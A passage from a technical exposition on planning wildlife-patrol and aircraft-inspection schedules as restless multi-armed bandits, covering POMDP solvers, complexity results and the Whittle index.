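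When both beliefs are 0.5, all four joint states are equally likely, so each plan is worth the average of its row. The second plan is best, at 1.01, while the best plan that starts at target 1 is worth 0.93. With only one round left, the patrol should instead go to target 1, which is worth 0.50 compared with 0.45 for target 0. Most of the two-round gain from starting at target 0 comes from timing, because poaching at target 1 increases before the patrol arrives, leaving more to catch. Visiting target 0 and then target 1, whatever the patrol finds, is worth 0.99. Using the finding to choose the next target adds the remaining 0.02.

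### Pruning

Some plans are never best, and a solver can delete their vectors. Staying at target 0 after finding nothing and leaving after finding an attack (the fourth row) is worse in every state than doing the opposite (the second row). In less obvious cases, a linear program finds the belief that maximizes the vector's margin over the best other vector. If that margin isn't positive, the solver can delete the vector.

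Seven of the eight vectors survive this test, but one of the seven is useless. It belongs to the last plan in the table, which starts at target 1, stays there after finding nothing and moves to target 0 after finding an attack. This plan is best, for example, when there is a 34% chance that both targets are low, a 16% chance that only target 1 is high and a 50% chance that both are high. Under that belief, an attack at target 1 is also evidence of poaching at target 0. Such a belief never arises when the targets are independent, because a finding at target 1 then changes only the belief about target 1. If moving to target 0 is right after finding an attack, it is therefore also right after finding nothing. Standard pruning keeps the vector because it tests all joint beliefs. Testing only the beliefs in which the targets are independent would remove it, but the test would no longer be a linear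 program.

The number of candidate plans grows extremely fast. A new plan combines one of $\binom{n}{k}$ actions with one of the existing D plans for each signal pattern, so before pruning, one step turns D vectors into as many as

$$\binom{n}{k}\,D^{\,n_o^k}$$

Without pruning, this gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 vectors after one to four steps for two targets and one patrol. For ten targets and three patrols, it gives 120 after one step, about 5 × 10¹⁸ after two and about 6 × 10¹⁵¹ after three, and each vector has 1,024 entries. At β = 0.9, it takes 44 steps to reduce the infinite-horizon error bound to 1% of the largest possible total reward.

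Qian and colleagues used incremental pruning, which never lists all these candidates. It combines the vectors for two signal patterns, prunes the result, then adds the vectors for the next pattern and prunes again. In the 1997 paper *Incremental Pruning*, Cassandra, Littman and Zhang (2013) show that no intermediate pruned set is larger than the final one. The workload therefore depends on how many vectors survive, which can be far fewer than the formula allows. In one of their tests, a maze with 11 states, four actions and six signals, 436 vectors remained after eight steps. Incremental pruning solved this problem in under six minutes, while listing all combinations failed to finish within eight hours on six of the nine test problems, including this one.

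But none of those problems had more than 16 states. In the patrol problem with ten similar targets, pruning after the first step removes nothing, since each of the 120 choices is best when its three targets are high and the other seven are low. In the second step, combining two of the eight signal patterns can produce 120 × 120 = 14,400 candidates for each action. Testing them for all 120 actions takes up to 1.7 million linear programs with 1,025 unknowns each, and the other six patterns must still be added. Cassandra and colleagues found that linear programs took over 95% of the running time even on their small problems. *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proposes four ways to speed up incremental pruning, but concludes that exact algorithms alone are unlikely to solve large POMDPs.

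### Searching by simulation

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, gives up on finding the best plan for every belief. It looks only for a good action at the current one, by simulating possible futures and storing the results in a tree. Each node of the tree stands for a history of actions and signals. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) outlines the procedure, which for the patrol problem works as follows:

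1. Draw a joint state at random from the current belief.
2. Choose a joint action, let a simulator draw the findings, the reward and the next state, and move to the node for the new history. Repeat until the history is one that the tree does not yet contain.
3. Add that history as a node, and continue with random actions for a rough estimate of the reward still to come.
4. Update the average total reward of each action along the path.

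After many simulations, the defender takes the action with the highest average, updates the beliefs with the real findings and starts again. In step 2, POMCP picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{m}}$$

where Q(h, a) is the average reward so far of action a after history h, N is the number of visits to that history, m is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions with few trials, so the search itself has to balance exploration and exploitation.

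Standard POMCP represents the belief by a collection of sampled states and keeps only those whose simulated signals match the real ones. Amato and Oliehoek (2014) point out in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* that this can fail when there are many signal patterns, because the simulations may never have produced the one that actually occurs. Qian and colleagues avoid the problem by exploiting independence between targets, keeping the exact belief for each target and drawing the ten intensities one by one. Sampling a joint state therefore takes ten random draws, and the effort hardly changes if there are a million joint states instead of a thousand.

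The number of branches matters because POMCP keeps a separate average for each joint action after each history and has to try every one at least a few times. With ten targets and three patrols, there are 120 averages for the first round, 115,200 for the second and about 111 million for the third. A few trials are also too few for an accurate average. If each of three patrols has an even chance of finding an attack, the reward for one round has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so it takes 75 simulations to reduce the standard error of an average to 0.1 and 300 to reduce it to 0.05. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) identifies this slow convergence as a main weakness of sampling solvers. Trying every third-round action 75 times after each history would take over eight billion simulations.

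A theoretical bound gives a similar figure. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) cites an error bound for this kind of search that does not depend on the size of the belief space, but contains the term $K^D/N$, where K is the number of actions times the number of signals, D is the depth of the tree and N is the number of simulations. With K = 960 and D = 3, the numerator is 885 million, so the bound is of little use until N is of that order.

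In the experiments of Qian and colleagues, POMCP ran out of memory when planning three rounds ahead with ten targets and three patrols. At 50 bytes per branch, the full tree would take up 44 gigabytes. POMCP builds only the parts of the tree that it visits, but if it visits few of them, it has little basis for choosing between third-round actions.

Qian and colleagues conclude that on large problems POMCP amounts to the myopic policy, which considers only one round. They limited the number of simulations so that POMCP took about as long as the index policy they were comparing it with, and this limit probably mattered more than memory. A tree for two rounds has fewer than a million branches, so memory alone doesn't explain the result, whereas the simulations had 115,200 second-round averages to estimate. Even a three-round plan would be short for this problem, because three patrols make only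 nine visits in that time and there are ten targets.

### What newer solvers reach

Computers and algorithms have improved since 2016. SARSOP, a widely used solver, computes vectors only at a sample of beliefs that a good policy is likely to reach from the starting belief. It also keeps lower and upper bounds on the optimal value, so the user can see how far the solution might be from optimal.

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) used SARSOP to plan inspections and repairs. Each component has three conditions, three possible actions and three signals. The largest system SARSOP could handle had four components, which means 81 joint states, 81 joint actions and 81 signal patterns. The model is this large partly because an uninspected component gives one of the three signals at random.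 Using a blank signal instead, as in the patrol model, would reduce the number of branches from 6,561 to 625.

A patrol problem with six targets and two patrols has 64 joint states, 15 actions and four signal patterns per action. All three numbers are smaller than in the four-component system, so a near-exact solution should be possible today, although a discount factor closer to 1 than Bhustali and colleagues' 0.8 would make the problem harder. A near-exact solution is less certain for ten targets and three patrols, a problem with nearly 13 times as many states as the four-component system but far fewer branches. Qian and colleagues did not test a solver of this type.

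Faster hardware may let sampling solvers plan only slightly further ahead. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents a solver that runs very many simulations in parallel and is at least 20 times as efficient as a leading earlier parallel solver. But if the search explores all branches equally, planning one more round ahead for ten targets and three patrols takes 960 times as much work, so a factor of 20 adds less than half a round.

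*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) shrinks the search tree by merging nodes that represent similar situations, even at different depths. This suits patrols because old findings matter less over time. At the ranger post, where the difference between two beliefs shrinks by 40% a day, histories that differ only in what a patrol found a week ago lead to almost the same belief. The difference shrinks much less within three rounds, so merging should help long plans more than short ones. Merging does not reduce the number of joint actions.

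### Splitting the search

Amato and Oliehoek's version of POMCP handles the large number of joint actions by keeping averages for small groups of agents, rather than for each joint action, and adding them up to rank the joint actions. For patrols, the natural group is a single target. The search would then keep 20 averages per history, two for each of the ten targets (protected and unprotected), and choose the three targets where protection appears to add most. Each target belongs to 36 of the 120 joint actions, so with random choices the average for protecting it would receive 36 times as many simulations as the average for a single joint action.

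Another version gives each group its own tree. A single target has three branches per round (no patrol, a patrol that finds nothing and a patrol that finds an attack), so it has 27 histories after three rounds. Ten such trees have 270 histories in total, compared with 885 million in the joint tree.

The price is accuracy. Amato and Oliehoek expect good results only if the true value is close to a sum over the groups, and they offer no guarantee relative to the optimum. One of their theorems shows that, when the groups do not overlap, the errors cancel if the search samples each group's actions independently. A limit of three patrols rules that out, since protecting one target leaves only two patrols for the other nine. If the search draws the three targets uniformly at random, this happens to do no harm. Suppose that protecting target i adds $g_i$ to the value, and that all these gains add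 up to G. The difference between the two averages for target i is then

$$g_i-\tfrac{1}{9}(G-g_i)=\tfrac{10}{9}\,g_i-\tfrac{1}{9}\,G$$

and the targets keep their order. Once the search starts to favour promising combinations, which is the point of the method, the order may change. The more basic difficulty is that the value of a patrol plan isn't a sum in the first place, as the case with one round left showed.

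Galesloot and colleagues tested how well such splitting works. In one problem, agents stand in a line and each fights a fire in the house to its left or right. Solvers that planned for the whole team could not run with more than 20 agents, which already have about a million joint actions, while the split versions handled 64. With few agents, planning for the whole team did better. Splitting also helped in tasks where the groups were only a rough guess at who would need to cooperate, which is encouraging for patrols. But each firefighter chooses freely between two houses, so these tests do not show how well splitting works under a shared limit.

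Bhustali and colleagues gave each component its own decision-maker, which learned by trial and error. When the system needed all four components to work, the learned policies cost on average 0.3% more than the near-optimal SARSOP solution. When it needed only one, they cost 10.3% more, because the decision-makers had to agree on which components to maintain. Ten managers, each responsible for one target, would face a similar problem in sharing three patrols. If they decided independently, they might send four patrols or none.

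Cohen and Parmentier (2020) keep the shared limit in the model. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* covers any set of independent POMDPs that draw on common resources, with airplane maintenance as its main example. At each decision, they solve an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, in place of the joint problem. They also compute an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. For 20 components with five states each, or about 10¹⁴ joint states, their policies came within 10% of that bound. Earlier methods had handled at most ten components with two states each.

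This is the best evidence that a defender can plan for 20 targets with a known margin of error, but it holds only for a fixed number of rounds and for components that all produce a signal before each decision. An aircraft's sensors record data on every flight, but an area without a patrol produces no data. One could fit patrols into the model by adding the last signal, or its absence, to each target's state, which would increase the number of states from two to six. The bound might then be looser, because most targets would produce no signal in most rounds.

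## What complexity theory proves about restless bandits

The counts in the last section show that certain methods become infeasible as n grows, but not that all methods do. The classical bandit has as many joint states, yet Gittins's index solves it one arm at a time. When Krishna and colleagues call their joint problem intractable, they mean only by direct computation. Ruling out any faster method requires a theorem about all algorithms. Complexity theory has such theorems, though most depend on an unproved assumption.

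### Time, memory and PSPACE

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. For patrols the input is the list of matrices and rewards for the n targets, which is short, and not the table of joint states. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast algorithm. (An optimization problem becomes a yes-or-no problem if one asks whether some policy earns more than a given amount.)

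PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning patrols for a limited number of rounds is in PSPACE because an algorithm can work through the branches of the joint problem one at a time, reusing the same memory and keeping only the current branch and a few running totals. Each extra round multiplies the time but adds only a little to the memory.

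A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast translation can turn any problem in PSPACE into a case of it. A fast algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for everything in PSPACE, which includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A PSPACE-complete problem is PSPACE-hard and also belongs to PSPACE. PSPACE-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P and PSPACE differ, which few computer scientists doubt but nobody has proved.

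### The theorem on restless bandits

The central result comes from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*. They consider n arms that share the states 1 to M. In each round the player sees all the states and plays one arm, i(t). That arm moves by T1 and the others move by T0, and the player pays

$$C(t)=c\big(x_{i(t)}\big)+\sum_{i\neq i(t)}d(x_i)$$

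where $x_i$ is the state of arm i, and c and d are the costs of played and unplayed arms. The aim is the lowest average cost in the long run. The theorem is that this problem is PSPACE-hard even if both transition rules are deterministic. The arms then differ only in their starting states, and there is no chance and no hidden information anywhere.

The 1994 paper states the theorem without a proof. *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, the 1999 journal version, describes the restless bandit problem as PSPACE-complete. Its main result is stronger. Finding the best control for a network of queues provably takes exponential time, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

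### How a row of arms can act as a computer

In *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Witter and Hellerstein (2024) give a full proof for a closely related problem, where the planner must collect a reward of at least R in every round while minimizing discounted cost. They credit the proof's key technique to the 1994 paper.

The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape of cells and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine has a finite list of internal conditions. At each step, a fixed table gives the new symbol, the new condition and the direction the head moves, based on the current condition and the symbol under the head. Deciding whether a machine that uses only n cells ever halts is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

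Witter and Hellerstein use one arm for each cell. The arm's state records the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's condition. When the head moves, say from cell 3 to cell 4, arm 4 must now record the condition. This is difficult because the arms are independent, so nothing in arm 3 can affect arm 4. Only the planner can pass the condition on, through the choice of which arm to play, and the planner might deliberately pass on the wrong one.

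A shared clock prevents this. Each arm's state includes a counter that advances every round, so the arms stay synchronized without interacting. Each tick of the counter corresponds to one cell and one condition. While the planner copies the message, arm 3 supplies the required reward R at every tick except the one for cell 4 and the correct condition. At that tick, the planner can meet the requirement only by playing arm 4, which writes the condition into arm 4's state.

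A second run of ticks detects any false copies. An arm that holds a copy subtracts R at the tick for its own cell and condition, while arm 3 adds 2R at the correct tick and R at the others. The net is R if the copy is correct but zero if it is false, so a false copy makes the planner miss the requirement.

The planner first chooses between a safe option with a moderate penalty and the simulation, which has no penalty unless the machine halts and a large one if it does. Choosing even roughly well requires knowing whether the machine halts. The drawback of the construction is that each arm needs many states. For a machine with ten cells and five conditions, the clock alone has 110 readings.

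### What hidden states add

Hidden states make planning hard even for a single process. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared three versions of a sequential decision problem. The problem is in P when states are visible, PSPACE-complete when signals are noisy and the number of rounds is limited (a finite-horizon POMDP), and NP-complete when there are no signals. The version without signals is therefore probably easier than the one with noisy signals. A ten-round plan without signals is a list of ten actions, but with two possible signals per round, the plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 signal histories.

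They also showed that a fast program with modest memory most likely cannot carry out the optimal policy, no matter how much computation is done in advance. A defender facing a general POMDP may therefore spend a year on a supercomputer without getting an optimal plan that a laptop can follow in the field. Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best such policy in a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the exact expected reward of one of these policies is hard, although simulation can estimate it.

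Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that if there is no last round, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy earns more than a given amount, with or without discounting. They built on an older result about random processes that give no signals.

Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proves undecidability even for small processes. In patrol terms, take a target with 18 levels of intensity that never gives a signal. No algorithm can decide, for every choice of T1, T0 and starting belief, whether some sequence of protected and unprotected rounds raises the probability of one particular level above 1/18. With 28 levels, the problem is undecidable even for some fixed T1 and T0, with only the starting belief varying.

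The proof encodes a word puzzle, the Post correspondence problem. Given pairs of words such as (a, ab) and (bc, c), the task is to find an order, with repeats allowed, in which the first words and the second words spell the same text. The first pair followed by the second gives "abc" both ways. No algorithm solves every such puzzle, even with only five pairs. Rote turns each pair into a matrix so that multiplying matrices joins words, and the final probability exceeds the cutoff exactly when the two texts agree. In this encoding, the margin above the cutoff shrinks exponentially as the texts get longer.

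Differences that small don't matter to a defender who discounts the future. By planning further ahead, an algorithm can approximate the optimal value as closely as one likes. It fails to decide how that value compares with the given amount only if the two are exactly equal, because its upper and lower bounds then always stay on opposite sides of the amount. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate answers, but the extension can hold only where distant rounds are not discounted.

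### How much of this applies to patrols

The 1994 theorem also applies to restless bandits with hidden states. If the defender knows the starting states and the rules are deterministic, every belief is 0 or 1 and signals add no information. The general hidden-state problem includes these cases, so it is at least as hard as they are. But the patrol model is narrower than the general problem in other respects.

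Passive targets yield no reward or penalty in this model, whereas the theorem relies on a penalty for unplayed arms. A variation on the clock design shows that this penalty isn't essential. Suppose arm 3 has to pass one bit, 0 or 1, to arm 4, at a tick when no other arm yields points. Arm 4 yields one point if the planner plays it. If the bit is 0, arm 3 yields nothing, so the planner must play arm 4 to score. If the bit is 1, arm 3 yields one point if played, but permanently stops yielding points if not. Arm 4 records a 0 if the planner plays it and a 1 otherwise.

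Each arm also has a round in which only it can give a reward, so the planner misses a reward later if an arm goes dead. If an arm also goes dead when the machine reaches a forbidden condition, the planner can earn a reward in every round only by faithfully simulating a machine that never reaches one. Deciding whether the planner can earn a reward in every round is therefore PSPACE-hard when only played arms give rewards.

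The same construction works with discounted rewards, since a perfect score at β = 0.9 is a total of 10. But discounting makes approximation easier. With known states and deterministic rules, trying every sequence of 44 plays gives a plan within 1% of the largest possible total. For n arms there are $n^{44}$ such sequences, so this method runs in polynomial time, but ten arms would require 10⁴⁴ trials.

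The number of states per arm matters more. If all arms share the same matrices and rewards and have two visible states, the player needs to know only how many arms are in each state. Twenty arms then have 21 possible situations instead of 1,048,576, and linear programming solves the problem quickly. Counting arms this way also works for any fixed number of states. Unless P equals PSPACE, the theorem can therefore hold only if the number of states grows with the number of arms.

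Patrol targets do not allow this shortcut, because they can have different matrices and the defender has a separate belief about each. Each belief also depends on how long ago the defender last visited the target. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (Guha, Munagala and Shi, 2007) uses this dependence on time to prove NP-hardness for arms with only two underlying states. In the proof, each arm gives the highest reward if the player returns to it at exact intervals, and deciding whether all the intervals fit into one timetable is NP-complete. For example, intervals of 2, 4 and 4 rounds fit, but intervals of 2 and 3 do not, because both arms would eventually be due in the same round even though they would fill only five rounds in six.

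These arms, however, always recover after a fixed wait and never sooner. A neglected two-level target cannot behave like that, because each round the belief about it moves a constant fraction of the remaining distance to its long-run level. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) also derives NP-hardness from a scheduling problem, again for a related class of bandits rather than two-level Markov chains. Rote's smallest examples use a single process with six or seven states. Three two-level targets have eight joint states, but their joint matrices are products of smaller matrices, so his proof does not carry over.

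The complexity of the patrol problem with two levels per target thus appears to be open. The problem is in PSPACE over a limited number of rounds, but none of these proofs shows that it is PSPACE-hard or even NP-hard, and none gives a fast exact algorithm.

### Guarantees short of the optimum

Unless P equals PSPACE, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal reward for restless bandits in general. Guha and colleagues point out that the proof of the 1994 theorem shows it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the best achievable reward is above zero. A method that always secured even a millionth of the optimum would settle that question.

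There is a guarantee for a special class of restless bandits. Each arm is good or bad, and its state changes in the same way whether or not it is played. An arm is more likely to be good next round if it is good now than if it is bad. The player plays one arm per round, which reveals that arm's state without error and yields a reward r if the arm is good. The player tries to maximize the long-run average reward.

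The method puts an imaginary charge λ on each play. For arm i alone, let $h_i$ be the most that it can earn per round after charges. The best way to earn it is to keep playing while the arm is good and, after finding it bad, to wait a certain number of rounds before trying again. If V is the best average reward for all the arms together, then for any λ

$$\lambda+\sum_i h_i\ \ge\ V$$

because a player who could spread the plays freely over time, with one per round on average, would earn at least V and at most the left-hand side. Raising λ lowers the $h_i$, so at some point λ equals their sum, and each side is then at least V/2.

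With this λ, the player stays with an arm just found good. If there is none, it tries any arm whose wait is over, and if all the arms are still waiting, it does nothing. Guha and colleagues count a round with a play as earning at least λ, and a round without one as earning the sum of the $h_i$, because every arm is then waiting just as it would on its own. Every round therefore earns at least V/2 on average, apart from a small error in computing λ.

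For example, take five arms with r = 1 that each have a 10% chance of switching state per round. The balanced charge is about 0.56, and the player returns to a bad arm after five rounds. This policy earns at least 0.56 per round, and by the same inequality with the best choice of λ, no policy can earn more than 0.83. Guha and colleagues also prove a factor of 2 for a modified version of Whittle's index, which extends to k plays per round. In some cases the upper bound from the inequality is almost 1.58 times the true optimum, so no proof that relies on this bound can establish a factor below about 1.58.

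The myopic policy has no such guarantee, and its reward can fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows with n. Suppose one site yields 1 point every round, and nine others are each good a tenth of the time and yield 9 points only when good. An unexplored site yields 0.9 points on average, so the myopic policy never leaves the first site. But there is a 61% chance that at least one of the nine is good. If good spells last for thousands of rounds, a player who searches can average more than 5 points per round.

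In other classes the myopic policy is optimal. *On Optimality of Greedy Policy for a Class of Standard Reward Function* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2011) derives a condition on β that guarantees this for certain reward functions, with examples from radio. Because solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-hard, *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) instead presents a method intended to keep the loss small when there are many arms.

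Guha and colleagues extend their factor-of-2 guarantee to what they call monotone bandits, in which the chance that an arm has left the state where the player last saw it never falls over time. They also prove that if this chance can rise and fall arbitrarily, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the optimum to within a certain power of n, unless P equals NP.

The ranger post fails the monotone condition even if detection is perfect. The morning after a patrol finds an area busy, the chance that the area is quiet is 50%. Without further visits, that chance falls to 40%, then 34%, and eventually 25% as the poachers come back. Of the two targets that Qian and colleagues made up, the slow one would satisfy the condition under perfect detection, but the faster one would not, because its chance of being quiet falls from 40% to 22% after one round without a patrol. With imperfect detection,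 the condition does not apply as stated, because a patrol never establishes which state the target was in.

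## Aircraft visits with perfect detection

The aircraft model of Le Ny and colleagues has k unmanned aircraft and n sites, each with two states. A visit reveals a site's state without error and does not change it. These two assumptions make it possible to solve the single-site problem exactly and use the solution to plan for thousands of sites. An aircraft that visits site i earns $R_i$ if the site is in its rewarding state and nothing otherwise. *Performance Optimization for Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Le Ny, 2008), the thesis version with the full proofs, gives the example of ships that may dump bilge water at sea, where an aircraft earns the reward only if it arrives while a ship is dumping.

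Let $p_i$ be the belief that site i is in its rewarding state. A site in that state is in it again next round with probability $q_1$, and a site in the other state enters it with probability $q_0$. The next belief is therefore $q_1$ or $q_0$ after a visit, depending on what the aircraft saw. Without a visit it is

$$f(p)=p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0$$

Flying from one site to another costs nothing in this model and takes no time, so any k sites are always within reach.

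### Where the myopic policy goes wrong

Le Ny and colleagues use an example with two sites and one aircraft to show that the myopic policy is not optimal. Site 1 is always in its rewarding state and yields $R_1=1$ at every visit. Site 2 yields $R_2=3$ when it is rewarding and switches state every round, but the planner does not know which rounds are rewarding. The planner believes with probability 0.3 that Site 2 is rewarding now, and β = 0.9.

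A visit to site 2 is worth 0.9 points in the first round, so the myopic policy goes to site 1. In the second round the belief about site 2 is 0.7 and a visit there is worth 2.1 points, so the aircraft goes there and learns which rounds are rewarding. The alternative is to inspect site 2 immediately. The rewards per round are:

| State of site 2 at the start | Probability | Site 2 first | Myopic order |
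|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding | 0.3 | 3, 1, 3, 1, … | 1, 0, 3, 1, … |
| Not rewarding | 0.7 | 0, 3, 1, 3, … | 1, 3, 1, 3, … |

Inspecting site 2 first loses an expected 0.1 points in the first round. In the second round it earns 2.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the myopic order, because the aircraft no longer wastes a visit when site 2 is unrewarding. From the third round on, the rewards are the same. Inspecting site 2 first therefore gains 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17 points overall, for a total of 19.09 compared with 18.92. If β were below one third, the myopic order would be better.

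The loss is less than 1% here, but it can be far larger when good spells last a long time, as in the last section's example with nine unexplored sites.

### From a limit to a price

Whittle's method replaces the limit of k visits per round, which links the sites, with a price. It does so in four steps.

1. Relax the limit. Instead of exactly k visits in every round, require only k per round on average, with later rounds discounted. The expected discounted number of passive site-rounds must then equal $(n-k)/(1-\beta)$. Every policy that keeps the strict limit also satisfies this weaker one, so the best reward under the weaker limit is at least as high.
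2. Pay a subsidy λ each time a site is passive, and subtract $\lambda(n-k)/(1-\beta)$ from the total. For a policy that satisfies the weaker limit, the payments and the subtraction cancel, so its total stays the same.
3. Drop the limit altogether. The planner may now visit any number of sites in any round, so the best total can only go up.
4. Solve each site separately. With no limit left, nothing links the sites, because they change independently and their rewards and subsidies simply add up.

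If $J_i(p_i;\lambda)$ is the most that site i can earn in rewards and subsidies, and V is the best reward under the original limit, the result is

$$V\;\le\;G(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i(p_i;\lambda)-\lambda\,\frac{n-k}{1-\beta}$$

This bound holds for every λ, so the planner can search for the λ that minimizes it. The search is easy because G is convex. The slope of G at a given subsidy is the expected discounted number of passive site-rounds minus the required number. The subsidy is too low if the sites would receive more than k visits per round on average, and too high if they would receive fewer. The minimum of G equals the best reward under the weaker limit. The inequality behind the factor-of-2 guarantee in the last section has the same form, but with a charge for each play instead of a subsidy for each rest.

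In the two-site example, a subsidy of 0.8 is too low because it makes site 1 worth visiting in every round and site 2 in every other round, which would take one and a half aircraft. The bound is then 20.21. At a subsidy of 1.2, site 1 is never worth visiting, the aircraft is idle half the time, and the bound is 19.97. At a subsidy of 1, visiting site 1 and leaving it alone are equally good, so the aircraft can skip site 1 whenever it visits site 2. The bound is then 19.09, which equals what the planner earns by inspecting site 2 first, so no policy can do better.

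### The subsidy, indexability and the Whittle index

The single-site problem has one remaining choice per round, between the subsidy and a visit. Its optimal value satisfies

$$J(p)=\max\big\{\lambda+\beta J(f(p)),\;\;pR+\beta p\,J(q_1)+\beta(1-p)\,J(q_0)\big\}$$

The passive set at subsidy λ contains all beliefs at which leaving the site unvisited is at least as good as visiting it. A site is indexable if this set never shrinks as λ rises and grows from no beliefs to every belief. The Whittle index of a belief p is then the smallest λ at which p belongs to the passive set. The index policy visits the k sites with the highest indices.

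In the example, the earlier comparison also gives the index of site 2 at belief 0.3. A subsidy of λ is equivalent to a second site that always yields λ, so site 1 acted as a subsidy of 1. If the subsidy is λ instead of 1, inspecting site 2 first has an advantage of 0.9 − λ + 0.27λ. This is zero at λ = 0.9/0.73, so the index of site 2 is about 1.23. The index of site 1 is 1, so the index policy starts at site 2, even though the expected reward there is only 0.9, and continues optimally from then on.

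Whittle found an example in which a higher subsidy for leaving a project alone makes it better to work on it. The same thing happens with a machine that is due for an overhaul costing 1. After the overhaul, the machine never needs attention again. Without the overhaul, it needs a mechanic every day from tomorrow, and each day without one costs 100. The mechanic's visits are free, so with no subsidy it is better to skip the overhaul. With a subsidy of 1 for each day without work and β = 0.9, skipping the overhaul earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, while the overhaul costs 1 today and earns subsidies worth 9 from tomorrow on. The subsidy changes the best action from passive to active, so the machine cannot be ranked against others by a single subsidy level.

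### Why ranking by index is only a heuristic

Under the relaxed limit, the index gives an optimal policy, which visits every site whose index is above the best price and none whose index is below it. When a site's index equals the price, visiting and not visiting are equally good, so the planner can mix the two to make the average number of visits meet the limit. The number of visits still varies from round to round. A strict limit requires the planner to send exactly k aircraft every round, so in some rounds it must skip sites above the price, and in others it must send aircraft to sites below it.

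In Gittins's problem, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index, and one index per arm is enough to choose optimally because an arm stays unchanged until the gambler plays it. A restless site, however, may no longer be rewarding by the time an aircraft is free.

The index policy becomes suboptimal in this example if site 1 also switches state every round and is known to be rewarding now. The indices are still 1 for site 1 and 1.23 for site 2, so the policy inspects site 2 first, but starting at site 1 is better. Starting at site 1 loses 2 points if site 2 is rewarding now, which has probability 0.3, and gains 1 point otherwise. From the second round on, the rewards are the same either way. The expected advantage of starting at site 1 is therefore 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points, which gives a total of 17.77 instead of the index policy's 17.67.

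The index of site 2 is too high because it includes the benefit of freeing the aircraft in the second round if site 2 turns out to be unrewarding. This assumes that the aircraft can earn λ elsewhere in every round, but there is nothing to earn at site 1 in the second round. The true value of an aircraft alternates between rounds, whereas the relaxed problem uses the same λ in all of them. The upper bound is also less informative here, since it is still 19.09, about 7% above the true optimum.

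For long-run average rewards, the factor-of-2 guarantee by Guha and colleagues covers the aircraft model, as Niño-Mora notes.

### Proving that the sites are indexable

Le Ny and colleagues prove that, at any subsidy, a single cutoff separates the beliefs at which a visit is worthwhile from those at which it is not, and that this cutoff rises with the subsidy.

The argument starts from the fact that J is convex in p. With a limited number of rounds, each plan's value is linear in the belief, as in the joint problem, so the value of the best plan is the maximum of several straight lines and is therefore convex. Letting the number of rounds grow preserves convexity.

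Convexity has two consequences. One is that information never hurts. The belief f(p) is the average of $q_1$ and $q_0$ with weights p and 1 − p, so $J(f(p))\le p\,J(q_1)+(1-p)\,J(q_0)$. From the next round on, a planner who has just visited the site is therefore at least as well off as one who has not. If the expected reward pR is at least λ, a visit is better today as well. Hence it is optimal to visit at every belief above λ/R. (If λ is R or more, it is always optimal to rest.)

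It also follows that the beliefs at which a visit is optimal form an interval. The value of a visit is a straight line in p, because what happens next depends only on which of the two states the aircraft finds. If a visit is optimal at two beliefs, J meets this line at both. Between them, J cannot lie above the line because it is convex, and it cannot lie below the line because a visit is always possible. So J equals the value of a visit there, and visiting is optimal. Since the interval contains every belief from λ/R up to 1, the optimal rule is a threshold policy with some cutoff p*(λ).

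The last step is to calculate p*(λ) and check that it never falls as λ rises. Le Ny does this case by case. Without visits, the belief moves towards the long-run level $I=q_0/(1-q_1+q_0)$. Suppose that $q_1>q_0$, so that states tend to persist. If the cutoff is above I, a site at the cutoff can rest forever, because its belief only falls from there. Resting is then worth λ/(1 − β), and setting this equal to the value of a visit gives the cutoff. If the cutoff is below I, a resting site eventually crosses it, and the formula depends on how many rounds this takes. In every case the cutoff rises with λ, so the sites are indexable. Reversing the relation gives the index. For persistent sites, part of it is short:

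$$\lambda(p)=\begin{cases}pR & \text{if } p\le q_0 \text{ or } p\ge q_1\\[4pt] \dfrac{pR}{1-\beta(q_1-p)} & \text{if } I\le p<q_1\end{cases}$$

Between $q_0$ and I there is a longer formula with the number of rounds in it. Le Ny plots the case $q_1=0.8$, $q_0=0.2$ and β = 0.9. With R = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Rounds since last visit | Belief (last seen rewarding) | Index | Belief (last seen unrewarding) | Index |
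|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
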